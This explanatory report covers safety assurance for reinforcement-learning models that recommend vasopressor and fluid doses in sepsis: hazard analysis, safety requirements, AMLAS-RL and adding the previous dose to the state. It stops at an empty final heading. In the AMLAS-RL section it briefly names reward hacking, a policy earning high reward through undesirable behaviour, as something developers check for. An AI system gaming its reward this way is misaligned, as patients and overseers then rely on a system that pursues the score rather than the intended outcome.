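# Encoding safety requirements into reinforcement-learning models by changing the state space and the cost function

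## Reinforcement learning, and the sepsis treatment problem used to test the method

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that maximise a cumulative numerical reward. The reward is the agent's only objective, and it has no information beyond the features it observes. Safety engineers look for hazards, which *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) defines as situations that could lead to harm if nobody controls them. From each hazard, they derive requirements for the parts of the system. If one of those parts is a reinforcement-learning model, engineers can build a requirement into its training by changing the state space (what the agent observes) and the cost function (what training penalises).

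*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-documented case. It retrained a published model that recommends drug doses for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward favoured survival. The resulting policy, the rule that maps each patient's condition to a dose, recommended very large changes in a blood-pressure drug from one four-hour step to the next in 35% of test patients, compared with about 3% under the doctors' own dosing. A sudden increase in that drug can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Neither the model's inputs nor its objective included the change in dose from the previous step, so training gave the policy no direct reason to avoid large changes.

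### Sepsis and the 25 possible actions

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give antibiotics, and if blood pressure falls they give fluids into a vein. If fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock and needs vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, chiefly by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, puts hospital mortality in septic shock at over 40%. It describes the traditional treatment as giving fluids until they bring no further improvement, then starting vasopressors, with the aim of keeping mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. Clinicians still dispute the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, which is one reason for using reinforcement learning here. A supervised model needs examples of correct treatment to imitate, and nobody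 can say with confidence which recorded treatments were correct.

Jia and colleagues confined their safety work to vasopressors because these drugs act fast. Norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change of dose affects the patient almost at once, whereas fluids have a half-life of hours.

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public, anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Researchers select adults who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). Higher SOFA scores mean worse organ failure. The researchers divide each patient's record into four-hour windows, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and average or sum the measurements within each window. A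 full record has about 18 steps.

At every step the model chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible actions. Level 0 means no drug, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the non-zero doses that doctors gave. The table shows the vasopressor levels, in micrograms of norepinephrine equivalent per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min).

| Vasopressor level | Dose range | Median dose |
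|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

The actions are numbered from 0 to 24, with each number equal to five times the fluid level plus the vasopressor level. Action 4, for instance, is the top vasopressor level with no fluid, and action 20 is the top fluid level with no vasopressor. The model outputs only a level, and the median dose for that level is used as the actual dose. Going from vasopressor level 0 to level 4 in one step therefore changes a patient's dose by 0.786 mcg/kg/min. Clinicians usually regard anything above 0.5 as a high dose, and they rarely go above 1.0.

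The levels are also very unevenly spaced. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds 0.135, while moving from level 3 to level 4 adds 0.516. A doctor can raise a high dose a little at a time, but a policy restricted to these five levels cannot enter or leave the top level gradually.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

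- The states $S$ are the situations the agent can distinguish. Here a state is a patient's condition in one four-hour window, as given by age, laboratory values, vital signs and similar features.
- The actions $A$ are the 25 dose combinations.
- The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compare it to a prognosis.
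- The reward $R$ is the number the agent receives at each step.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 18 steps away keeps about 83% of its weight.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy from then on:

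$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the patient's record. If survival earns a large positive reward and death a large negative one, a high Q-value amounts to a forecast that the patient will probably do well after this dose.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the designer includes in the state. For example, two patients may have identical readings even though one has had heavy doses of vasopressor for two days and the other has had none. If the state does not record past doses, both patients are in the same state, and the model must recommend the same treatment for both.

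Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, point out that leaving past treatment out of the state assumes it can affect the future only through the measurements that are included. They consider this implausible for sepsis, since vasopressors have long-term cardiovascular side effects that do not show up in the next few readings. They trained agents on data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, in one-hour steps, with and without the cumulative past dose as an input. The agent without it recommended some vasopressor at every time point. Its average recommended doses were 1.6 to 1.8 times higher for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times higher for fluids than those of the agent with it.

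Lu and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative harm of treatment. A patient who has already had a great deal of treatment is less likely to benefit from more, and doctors tend to hold back. A model without treatment history can't account for either fact, so it overestimates the value of heavy treatment. Lu and colleagues could not tell which policy was actually better, and their agents' recommendations also changed with the random seed, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The direction of the effect does match the theory, however, and they report that all three earlier deep Q-network models for sepsis left out treatment history.

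### Q-learning and the double deep Q-network

Q-learning is a way of finding the best policy by estimating the Q-values that go with it. These optimal values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the state that follows. The algorithm starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them one observed step at a time:

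$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Suppose the current estimate for a dose is 8.0, the observed reward is −0.25, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 9.0, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target is −0.25 + 0.99 × 9.0 = 8.66. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 8.066. Over many repetitions, the updates spread the effect of each patient's survival or death from the end of the record back to the estimates for earlier decisions.

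A table of Q-values works when there are a few hundred states. It does not work when a state is a list of 48 continuous measurements, because hardly any two patients will ever share one. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The network takes in the patient's features and puts out 25 numbers, one per action. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared gap between the output and the target:

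$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right], \qquad Q_{\text{target}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$$

In the example above this loss would be 0.66 squared, or about 0.44.

Two things go wrong with the simple version. The target depends on the same parameters that training is changing, so it moves with every update and learning can become unstable. And the maximum tends to land on whichever action the network happens to overrate, which pushes the estimates upwards. The double deep Q-network deals with both by keeping a second copy of the network, the target network, whose parameters $\theta'$ catch up with the main network only now and then. The target becomes:

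$$Q_{\text{double-target}} = r + \gamma\, Q\!\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta'\right)$$

The main network picks the next action, and the target network estimates its value. If the main network values an action at 9.0 because of a chance error and the target network values it at 8.2, using the target network's estimate lowers the training target from 8.66 to about 7.87. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) swaps the two networks' roles in its verbal explanation, but its formula assigns them as described here. Once training ends, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

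### Learning from records alone

An agent can learn a video game by trying moves and seeing what happens. Experimenting this way on septic patients would be unacceptable, so the sepsis models use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded decisions. Each four-hour step in the database supplies one training example: the patient's state, the dose the doctor gave, the reward, and the state that followed. Q-learning can use this data because its target is based on the best next action, regardless of what the doctor did next. The model can therefore learn a policy that differs from the doctors' and, in principle, improves on it.

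This feature is also a weakness, because the maximum runs over all 25 actions, including some that doctors almost never chose for patients in that condition. If the network overrates one of those actions, a game-playing agent would try it, do badly and lower the estimate. An offline agent can't try it and has little or no data to correct the estimate. Lu and colleagues suspected that this kind of extrapolation caused their strangest result. For patients with SOFA scores under 5, their agents were five to seven times more likely than physicians to give vasopressors, but for the most severely ill they rarely recommended the maximum doses that physicians commonly gave. To counter the problem, the later model in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* is designed to underestimate the value of treatments that are rare in the data.

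Confounding is also a problem. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever the treatment. A model that lacks some of the information the doctors acted on may wrongly attribute deaths caused by the illness to the high doses.

Evaluating the finished policy is just as difficult, because nobody has followed it. Researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from data recorded under a different one. A common technique reweights each recorded case by how likely the new policy would be to make the same choices. If the new policy always takes one fixed action per state, the weight drops to zero at its first disagreement with the doctor, and from then on the estimate depends on a learned model of the patient rather than on the recorded data.

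### The two base models

The better-known of the two models is the AI Clinician, introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) and built from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions. A clustering algorithm sorted the patient records, each with 48 variables, into 750 discrete states, and the researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another. Survival at 90 days earned a reward of +100 and death −100, with a discount factor of 0.99. Because the table of transitions is finite, they could solve for the best policy directly, without a neural network.

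They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate American database. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment. The AI policy recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians.

Komorowski and colleagues took two precautions that bear on safety. They checked the Markov assumption by measuring how long patients stayed in each state, and found the exponential decay expected of a memoryless process. This test covers only durations, so it doesn't show whether earlier doses affect later outcomes. They also discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could recommend only treatments doctors had used reasonably often. This guards against bizarre single doses but does little to prevent sudden jumps in dose, because no dose and a high dose can each be common in their own states even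 when doctors rarely switch directly from one to the other.

The safety work builds on the model from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017). They represented the patient's state as a continuous vector of 48 features, for 17,898 patients, and trained a double deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The network's "dueling" design separately estimates how good the patient's condition is and how much the choice of dose adds to it.

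At the last step the agent receives +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. At the steps before that, it receives a smaller reward based on the SOFA score and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen:

$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}\!\left(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} = \text{SOFA}_t > 0\right) + C_1\left(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t\right) + C_2 \tanh\!\left(\text{Lactate}_{t+1} - \text{Lactate}_t\right)$$

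The constants are $C_0 = -0.025$, $C_1 = -0.125$ and $C_2 = -2$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the agent receives a small penalty at each step where a patient's organ failure persists unchanged. If SOFA rises from 8 to 10 and lactate rises by one unit, the reward is −0.25 − 1.52, or about −1.77. The tanh function flattens out for large changes, which keeps the lactate term between −2 and +2. Raghu and colleagues chose the form and the constants so that these intermediate rewards would not outweigh the final one.

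This formula doesn't include the dose, so an abrupt change in vasopressor dose can lower the reward only through its effect on later SOFA and lactate readings or on survival. The drug acts within minutes, but the model uses four-hour summaries, so a short collapse in blood pressure after an abrupt stop may barely show in the data. Doctors also made such changes in very few patients, so the network has few examples to learn from even when the harm does show.

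Before starting the safety work, Jia and colleagues changed the outcome from death in hospital to death within 90 days, because some patients go home when they are unlikely to survive. They also removed the time step from the features, leaving 47 features. The policy they learned this way is the *original policy*, and the doses doctors gave are the *clinician policy*.

Two details of the set-up do not quite match the earlier papers. Jia and colleagues describe their patients as the same cohort that Raghu and colleagues used, yet their training, validation and test sets add up to 25,247 patients, over 7,000 more than in the earlier study. The feature list of Raghu and colleagues contains no drug doses, whereas in 2021 Jia and colleagues included "fluids and vasopressors received" among their 47 features, as in the AI Clinician. The original policy therefore probably had some information about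 dosing, but it lacked a feature for the change from one dose to the next.

### Three meanings of "cost"

The word "cost" refers to three different things in this literature, and a safety requirement can enter through any of them.

Jia and colleagues use "cost function" to mean the function that training minimises by adjusting the network's parameters. It is usually called the *training loss*, and this report uses that name from here on. In the model of Raghu and colleagues, the training loss is the squared error given above plus a penalty for Q-values outside the range −20 to +20, which Jia and colleagues write as $\lambda_1 \max(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - 20,\ 0)$, where $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a Q-value of 23 adds $3\lambda_1$ to the loss. The penalty keeps Q-values in a sensible range and does not depend on the patient's outcome.

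A *penalty in the reward* is a negative number that the agent receives for something that happens to the patient or for one of its own actions. Raghu and colleagues already penalise rising lactate in this way, and a designer could subtract a further amount for every large dose change. Because the reward is part of the target, this penalty changes the Q-values themselves, including those of earlier actions that tend to lead to a large dose change later. The best policy still makes a large dose change if the expected gain in survival outweighs the penalty.

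A *constraint cost* is a second signal, separate from the reward, whose expected total must stay below a fixed limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ might be 1 whenever the dose jumps and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the limit. A policy must meet this condition no matter how much it improves survival. Adding the condition turns the model above into a variant called a constrained Markov decision process. Recent sepsis research has moved toward such constraints. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan et al.) imposes a "safety cost constraint" that encodes physiological safety boundaries. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combines constraints during training with a filter that checks recommendations when the model is in use.

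## How a hazard analysis produces requirements for the learned model

Designers need to know which of a model's mistakes could hurt a patient before they decide what it should observe and what its training should penalise. Whether a mistake could cause harm depends on who sees the recommendation, what they do with it and how the drug reaches the patient. Jia and colleagues therefore started with the hospital ward and worked back to the model.

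### From the ward to a list of hazards

The hazard analysis began with a diagram of the clinical workflow, the steps staff follow to treat a patient. Staff first screen for sepsis, which they suspect when the patient's early warning score is above 3 and there is at least one "red flag", such as a newly altered mental state. If the patient needs fluids or vasopressors, a doctor chooses initial doses and only then sees the model's recommendation. The doctor makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs, often adjusting them at the bedside within the doctor's general instructions.

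Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. Jia and colleagues designed theirs to record the doctor's choice of dose before showing a recommendation, so that a later trial could measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Researchers can then count the cases in which a doctor changed a correct dose to an incorrect one after seeing the advice.

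Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) to find what could go wrong in the delivery of vasopressors. SHARD adapts HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers apply to flows of material through a plant, to flows of information. For each flow, analysts use five guidewords to ask how it could deviate from its intended behaviour.

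| Guideword | Meaning | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing arrives when it should | No vasopressor given |
| Commission | Something arrives when it should not | Unnecessary vasopressor given |
| Early | It arrives too soon | Not analysed |
| Late | It arrives too late | Delay in giving vasopressor |
| Incorrect | The content is wrong | Wrong vasopressor; wrong single dose; sudden change of dose |

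The team skipped "early" because clinicians are still studying whether giving vasopressors sooner helps.

A sudden change involves two consecutive doses, each of which may be acceptable alone, so checking doses one at a time would miss it. Besides the blood-pressure and heart-rhythm problems described earlier, the team listed possible effects of a sharp drop in dose (stroke, kidney failure and heart attack) and of a sharp rise (stroke, raised pressure inside the skull and fluid in the lungs). They rated the severity as considerable to major, on a five-point scale from minor to catastrophic.

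### Tracing the hazard back to the model

The analysts then work backwards through the workflow, starting with the nurse who gives the drug. At each activity, they ask whether the deviation could arise there or come from the previous activity. A nurse might give a much higher dose because of a calculation error or because the doctor ordered it. The doctor might have ordered it without checking the current dose, or accepted a sharp increase that the model recommended. That recommendation might come from a flaw in the model's design or from incorrect patient data.

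One kind of deviation can also lead to another. For example, if a nurse forgets to add the drug to a new syringe, the omission causes a sudden drop in the patient's dose. The team found 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose.

| Causes | Where they arise | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Giving the drug | Kinked line, failed pump, syringe containing only saline, miscalculated dose |
| 7–9 | The doctor's final decision | Current dose not checked, sharp change accepted from the model |
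| 10–14 | Design and training of the model | Unsuitable features, reward, training loss, hyperparameters or training data |
| 15–19 | Data entering the model | Another patient's data, wrong units, incorrect test results |

Cause 9 combines a model failure with a human error, because a sharp change recommended by the model reaches the patient only if the doctor accepts it. Jia and colleagues limited the model's responsibility to its recommendation, so the model must avoid recommending a sharp change whether or not the doctor would accept it. From this they derived one requirement for the model's behaviour, R0, and five lower-level requirements to support it.

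| Requirement | In paraphrase | Cause it answers |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose must be close to clinician practice | The interface failure itself |
| R1 | The features must be sufficient to control sudden changes in dose | 10: insufficient features |
| R2 | The reward must recognise the desired clinical outcome | 11: coarse reward |
| R3 | The training loss ("cost function") must penalise hazardous behaviour | 12: unsuitable training loss |
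| R4 | Developers must tune the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on validation data | 13: poorly tuned hyperparameters |
| R5 | Developers must select patients by recognised criteria, namely Sepsis-3 | 14: unsuitable training data |

The hazard affects the model's design through R1 and R3. For R1, Jia and colleagues added the relative change in dose to the state space. For R3, they added a term to the training loss that penalises jumps of more than 0.75 mcg/kg/min. They could have put a similar penalty in the reward, but R2 concerns only the desired clinical outcome, and hazardous behaviour is covered by R3.

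The other requirements would be good practice for almost any reinforcement-learning model. The full analysis in Jia's thesis lists the same five model-related causes for a wrong single dose as for a sudden rise or drop. The guidewords identified the hazard, and the workflow showed where the model contributes to it, but the list of possible faults inside the model came from knowledge of machine learning. Such a list can be incomplete. Causes 10 to 14 omit the choice of actions, even though the wide gap below the top dose level itself forces large steps.

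Jia and colleagues also considered R1 to R5 satisfied before they made either change. They counted the existing 47 features towards R1 and the existing training loss towards R3. They found the large jumps only when they measured the doses, and then returned to R1 and R3. A model could therefore pass R1 to R5 and still be dangerous. Words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" in the lower-level requirements have a definite meaning only if somebody can measure R0.

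### Why SHARD stops at the edge of the network

SHARD suits the workflow because the number of activities is modest, and each has a recognisable purpose and few connections to the others. A clinician can sensibly say what happens if the doctor's decision arrives late.

Jia explains that a neural network has none of these properties. Every unit in a layer typically connects to every unit in the next, so nobody can trace a single flow from output back to input. In the network that Raghu and colleagues designed, two hidden layers of 128 units each would have 16,384 connections between them, and applying five guidewords to each connection would produce 81,920 questions. Most would have no useful answer, because a unit passes on a number every time the network runs, so "omission" and "late" mean little, and nobody can specify the correct value for a single unit that "incorrect" requires. Analysing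 whole layers is no easier, because a layer has no identifiable role either.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, raised the broader objection that traditional methods such as SHARD suit predictable systems, which always give the same output for the same input and starting conditions, but have limited use for systems that keep learning from experience. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the sepsis model, because its training ends before anyone uses it. After that, the same patient data always produce the same recommendation. But nobody can predict which policy the training will produce. Developers can use SHARD to identify a dangerous output, but they have to test the trained model to find out how often it occurs.

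### Arranging the evidence

Jia and colleagues collected the causes and their remedies in bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers, which are groups of related controls, lie between these parts.

The sepsis analysis uses two linked diagrams. The first centres on the model recommending a sharp dose change, with causes 10 to 14 as threats. For example, it shows three controls against an unsuitable training loss: the original loss with its penalty on extreme Q-values, the added penalty on dose jumps, and an evaluation on held-out patients. The second diagram centres on a sudden change in the dose the patient actually receives. Its threats include the model's recommendation, a kinked line and a failed pump, and its barriers include the doctor's judgement and the nurse's option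 of referring back to the doctor.

A safety case uses this material and supporting evidence to argue, in a structured way, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Jia and colleagues wrote theirs in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Their top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is "controlled", since nobody could eliminate it. They divided this claim by drug, then by hazard, then by barrier. They completed only the branch for sudden vasopressor changes and marked the branches for fluids and the other hazards as undeveloped.

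The argument covers R0 better in the thesis than in the 2021 article. In the article, the claim that the model meets its requirements covers only R1 to R4, and R5 falls under a separate claim about data. The count of large dose changes supports a general claim about evaluation. In the thesis, Jia gave R0 its own claim and attached the count directly to it, so a regulator can see which measurement is meant to show that the model avoids the hazard.

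The evidence for another barrier, interpretability, is weaker. This barrier is meant to help the doctor judge the model's advice, and the evidence for it is a ranking of the features that most influence whether the policy gives any vasopressor. Jia and colleagues merged dose levels 1 to 4 into a single category to produce the ranking, so it can't help a doctor understand why the model chose level 4 instead of level 1.

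The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases as prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to support a claim tend to overlook evidence against it. Jia accepts this criticism but takes it as a reason to write better safety cases.

### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

In the same year, Jia helped write a general version of this process, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and a failure at one stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

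The second stage translates a requirement on the system into one that developers can test on the model. For example, a self-driving car may need to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues turn this into performance requirements, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as recognising a person in any pose. They require both kinds for every model. They also advise developers to state how much risk is acceptable, possibly as a threshold above or below the performance of an existing system.

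By this standard, R0 is incomplete because it names the existing system, the doctors, but sets no threshold. None of R0 to R5 covers robustness either. If giving no vasopressor and giving the top dose have almost equal Q-values for some patient, a tiny change in one blood test result could switch the recommendation from one to the other.

AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised models trained on a fixed dataset. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. The main changes follow from the fact that an agent's actions affect what it observes next:

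- Developers assess safety over sequences of steps, because a single action may look harmless in isolation.
- A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three datasets that AMLAS requires. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.
- Developers record the reward function in the development log and look for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through undesirable behaviour.
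- After deployment, the error log covers the sequence of states around a failure as well as the faulty output.

Imrie and colleagues tried the process on a simulated delivery vehicle. They required it to have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before running out of energy, to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and to collide with an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. The verification team found that the vehicle met all three requirements in 500 random trials, with a success rate of 60.8%, an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collisions in 5.4% of trials. The team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle missed two of its three requirements.

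The example also shows that a usable requirement has to specify the statistic and the degree of confidence as well as the limit. Trips can average 15.5 steps even if many of them exceed 20. With 250 trials, the standard error of the success rate is about 3 percentage points, so a measured rate of 57.6% is not clear evidence that the true rate is below 60%.

AMLAS-RL leaves a practical problem for the sepsis model, because a verification team can't put a patient into a chosen condition the way it can put a simulated vehicle anywhere. The nearest equivalent is to select recorded patients who are especially likely to trigger a jump, such as those on the top dose whose blood pressure has just recovered.

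### A measurable version of R0

R0 doesn't define a sudden change or specify how close the policy must be to clinician practice. Jia and colleagues first give the threshold of 0.75 mcg/kg/min when they evaluate the original policy. They judged that the modified policy met R0, although it made large changes in 8% of patients, compared with 3% for the doctors. Because they never set a tolerance for this difference, they could have reached the same conclusion at 5% or 12%.

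The 0.75 limit is also awkward because it separates two jumps of similar size. At the median doses, a jump from level 0 to level 4 is 0.786 and counts as large, but a jump from level 1 to level 4 is 0.746 and doesn't. A limit of 0.7 would count both as large, and a limit of 0.5 would include every move into or out of level 4.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) give an example of a more measurable requirement. Applying AMLAS principles to the AI Clinician, they defined four unsafe scenarios by numerical limits on doses and patient measurements. They used a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions, to check whether the model and the doctors made unsafe decisions at different rates. That test suits a claim that the model is safer than doctors. It is less suitable for R0, because failing to find a difference does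 not show that the two rates are close, and a bad model could pass if the test included too few patients.

For R0, it is better to fix the largest acceptable difference in advance and require evidence that the true difference is smaller. A measurable version might read:

> The model shall be tested on records from patients not used in development. The test measures the share of patients for whom the model at least once recommends a vasopressor dose more than 0.7 mcg/kg/min above or below the dose given in the previous four-hour window. With 95% confidence, this share shall exceed the corresponding share for doctors by no more than 1 percentage point. The model's share shall never exceed 4%.

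The comparison uses the dose the patient actually received, because the doctor may have overruled the model's previous recommendation. The doctors' doses need to be converted to the same five levels so that the two counts are comparable. The requirement includes a fixed ceiling of 4% because doctors are an imperfect benchmark. Festor and colleagues classed about 2.2% of the recorded decision points as unsafe. In a hospital where abrupt changes were common, a purely relative requirement would allow the model to make them too. The values of 0.7, 1 point and 4% are illustrative, and intensive-care clinicians would have to justify the real ones.

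If $\hat p_m$ and $\hat p_d$ are the observed shares for the model and the doctors among $N$ patients, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference, the relative part of the requirement is approximately:

$$\hat p_m - \hat p_d + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_m(1-\hat p_m) + \hat p_d(1-\hat p_d)}{N}} \le \delta$$

Jia and colleagues did not publish counts for a limit of 0.7, but their counts for 0.75 show how demanding this is. The doctors made large changes for 60 of 2,160 test patients. With $\delta$ at 1 percentage point, a model could make them for at most 63. The modified policy made them for 170, so it would pass only if $\delta$ were above 6 points. The formula treats the two groups as independent, but they are the same patients, so a paired calculation would be more exact.

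Verification would require more patients. With 2,160, a model exactly as safe as the doctors would have just over a 60% chance of passing, and raising that to 90% would require about 4,600. The patients would also need to be new, because Jia and colleagues used the existing test set both to find the original fault and to judge the repair. The separate American database on which Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician is large enough to supply them.

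The verification team should count rises and drops separately, because they harm patients in different ways. A model could also match the doctors' overall rate of large changes but make them in the wrong patients, so clinicians would need to review the cases where the model recommends a large change and the doctor did not make one. To test robustness, the team could vary each patient's measurements within their normal error and count how often the recommendation crosses the limit.

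All these checks use patients' conditions after doses chosen by doctors. Jia and colleagues suggest a period in "silent mode", in which the model runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output. This would test single recommendations on live data, but the patients would still receive the doctors' doses. Testing the model over several steps, when its earlier advice has affected the patient's condition, would require a reliable patient simulator or a clinical trial.

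## Adding features so that the agent can see the hazard

A rule about sudden dose changes compares the dose the model recommends now with the dose the patient received in the previous four-hour window. A policy based only on the patient's present condition cannot make that comparison, which is why, according to Jia and colleagues, it may recommend dangerous jumps. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) list the same problem among the limitations of ICU-Sepsis, their public benchmark that simulates sepsis treatment and was built from MIMIC-III records. The remedy is state augmentation, adding a feature to the state so that the requirement depends only on the current state and action.

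### Why the penalty needs the previous dose

Let $v(a)$ be the vasopressor dose that goes with action $a$. A large change at step $t$ is then:

$$c_t = \mathbb{1}\left(|v(a_t) - v(a_{t-1})| > 0.75\right)$$

A function $f(s_t, a_t)$ of the current state and action cannot flag a large change in vasopressor dose if patients with different previous doses share a state. Suppose two patients are in the same state, but one received no vasopressor in the previous window and the other received the top dose. Giving the top dose now is a large change for the first patient and no change for the second, so $f$ would have to equal both 1 and 0 for the same inputs. The designer therefore has to put the two patients in different states.

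The simplest way is to make the new state a pair, $\tilde{s}_t = (s_t, a_{t-1})$, which holds the old state and the previous action. The penalty becomes an ordinary function of state and action:

$$\tilde{c}(\tilde{s}_t, a_t) = \mathbb{1}\left(|v(a_t) - v(a_{t-1})| > 0.75\right)$$

The right-hand side is the same as before, but $a_{t-1}$ is now part of the state. The transition function changes very little:

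$$\tilde{P}\big((s', b') \mid (s, b), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } b' = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is the previous action, and $b'$, the value that replaces it, is always the action just taken. The new process still satisfies the Markov assumption, so Q-learning works on it without modification. If the previous dose also affects how the patient responds, the designer can let the probability of $s'$ depend on $b$. At the start of a record, $b$ is the dose the patient was already on.

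Storing the whole previous action multiplies the number of states by 25. The rule concerns only vasopressors, so it is enough to store the previous vasopressor level, which has five values. Since only a move between levels 0 and 4 exceeds 0.75, a feature with three values (off, middle, top) would also be enough.

A policy without this feature could still guarantee that it never makes a large change, whatever dose the patient had before, by using only levels 1, 2 and 3, which all lie within 0.75 of every other level. But it would then give every patient a vasopressor, never stop the drug and never use the top dose.

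### Two patients with the same vital signs

Two patients can have the same mean arterial pressure of 68 mmHg and identical laboratory results but need different treatment. Patient A has had no vasopressor and needs none. Patient B is on the top dose, which is holding the pressure up, and needs a gradual reduction, starting with level 3.

Suppose the records contain 100 patients with these readings, 90 like A and 10 like B. The numbers below are invented.

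| Patients | True value of no drug | True value of level 3 | Doctors gave no drug | Doctors gave level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 like A | 10 | 7 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 like B | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

If the state leaves out the previous dose, the agent averages the outcomes of all patients who received each action. Its estimate for no drug is (85 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 86, or about 9.9, and its estimate for level 3 is (5 × 7 + 9 × 8) / 14, or about 7.6. It therefore recommends no drug for both patients, which stops patient B's treatment abruptly. The error is hard to detect because the doctors were cautious and stopped the drug abruptly in only one patient, whose outcome barely changes the average.

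With the previous dose in the state, the agent estimates 10 against 7 for patient A and 2 against 8 for patient B, so it recommends different actions. But the estimate of 2 now comes from a single patient. If that patient had happened to survive, the agent would have learned that stopping abruptly is safe. Adding the previous dose doesn't supply evidence about large dose changes that doctors rarely made. A penalty on large changes discourages them even when the records contain few examples.

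### The feature that Jia and colleagues added

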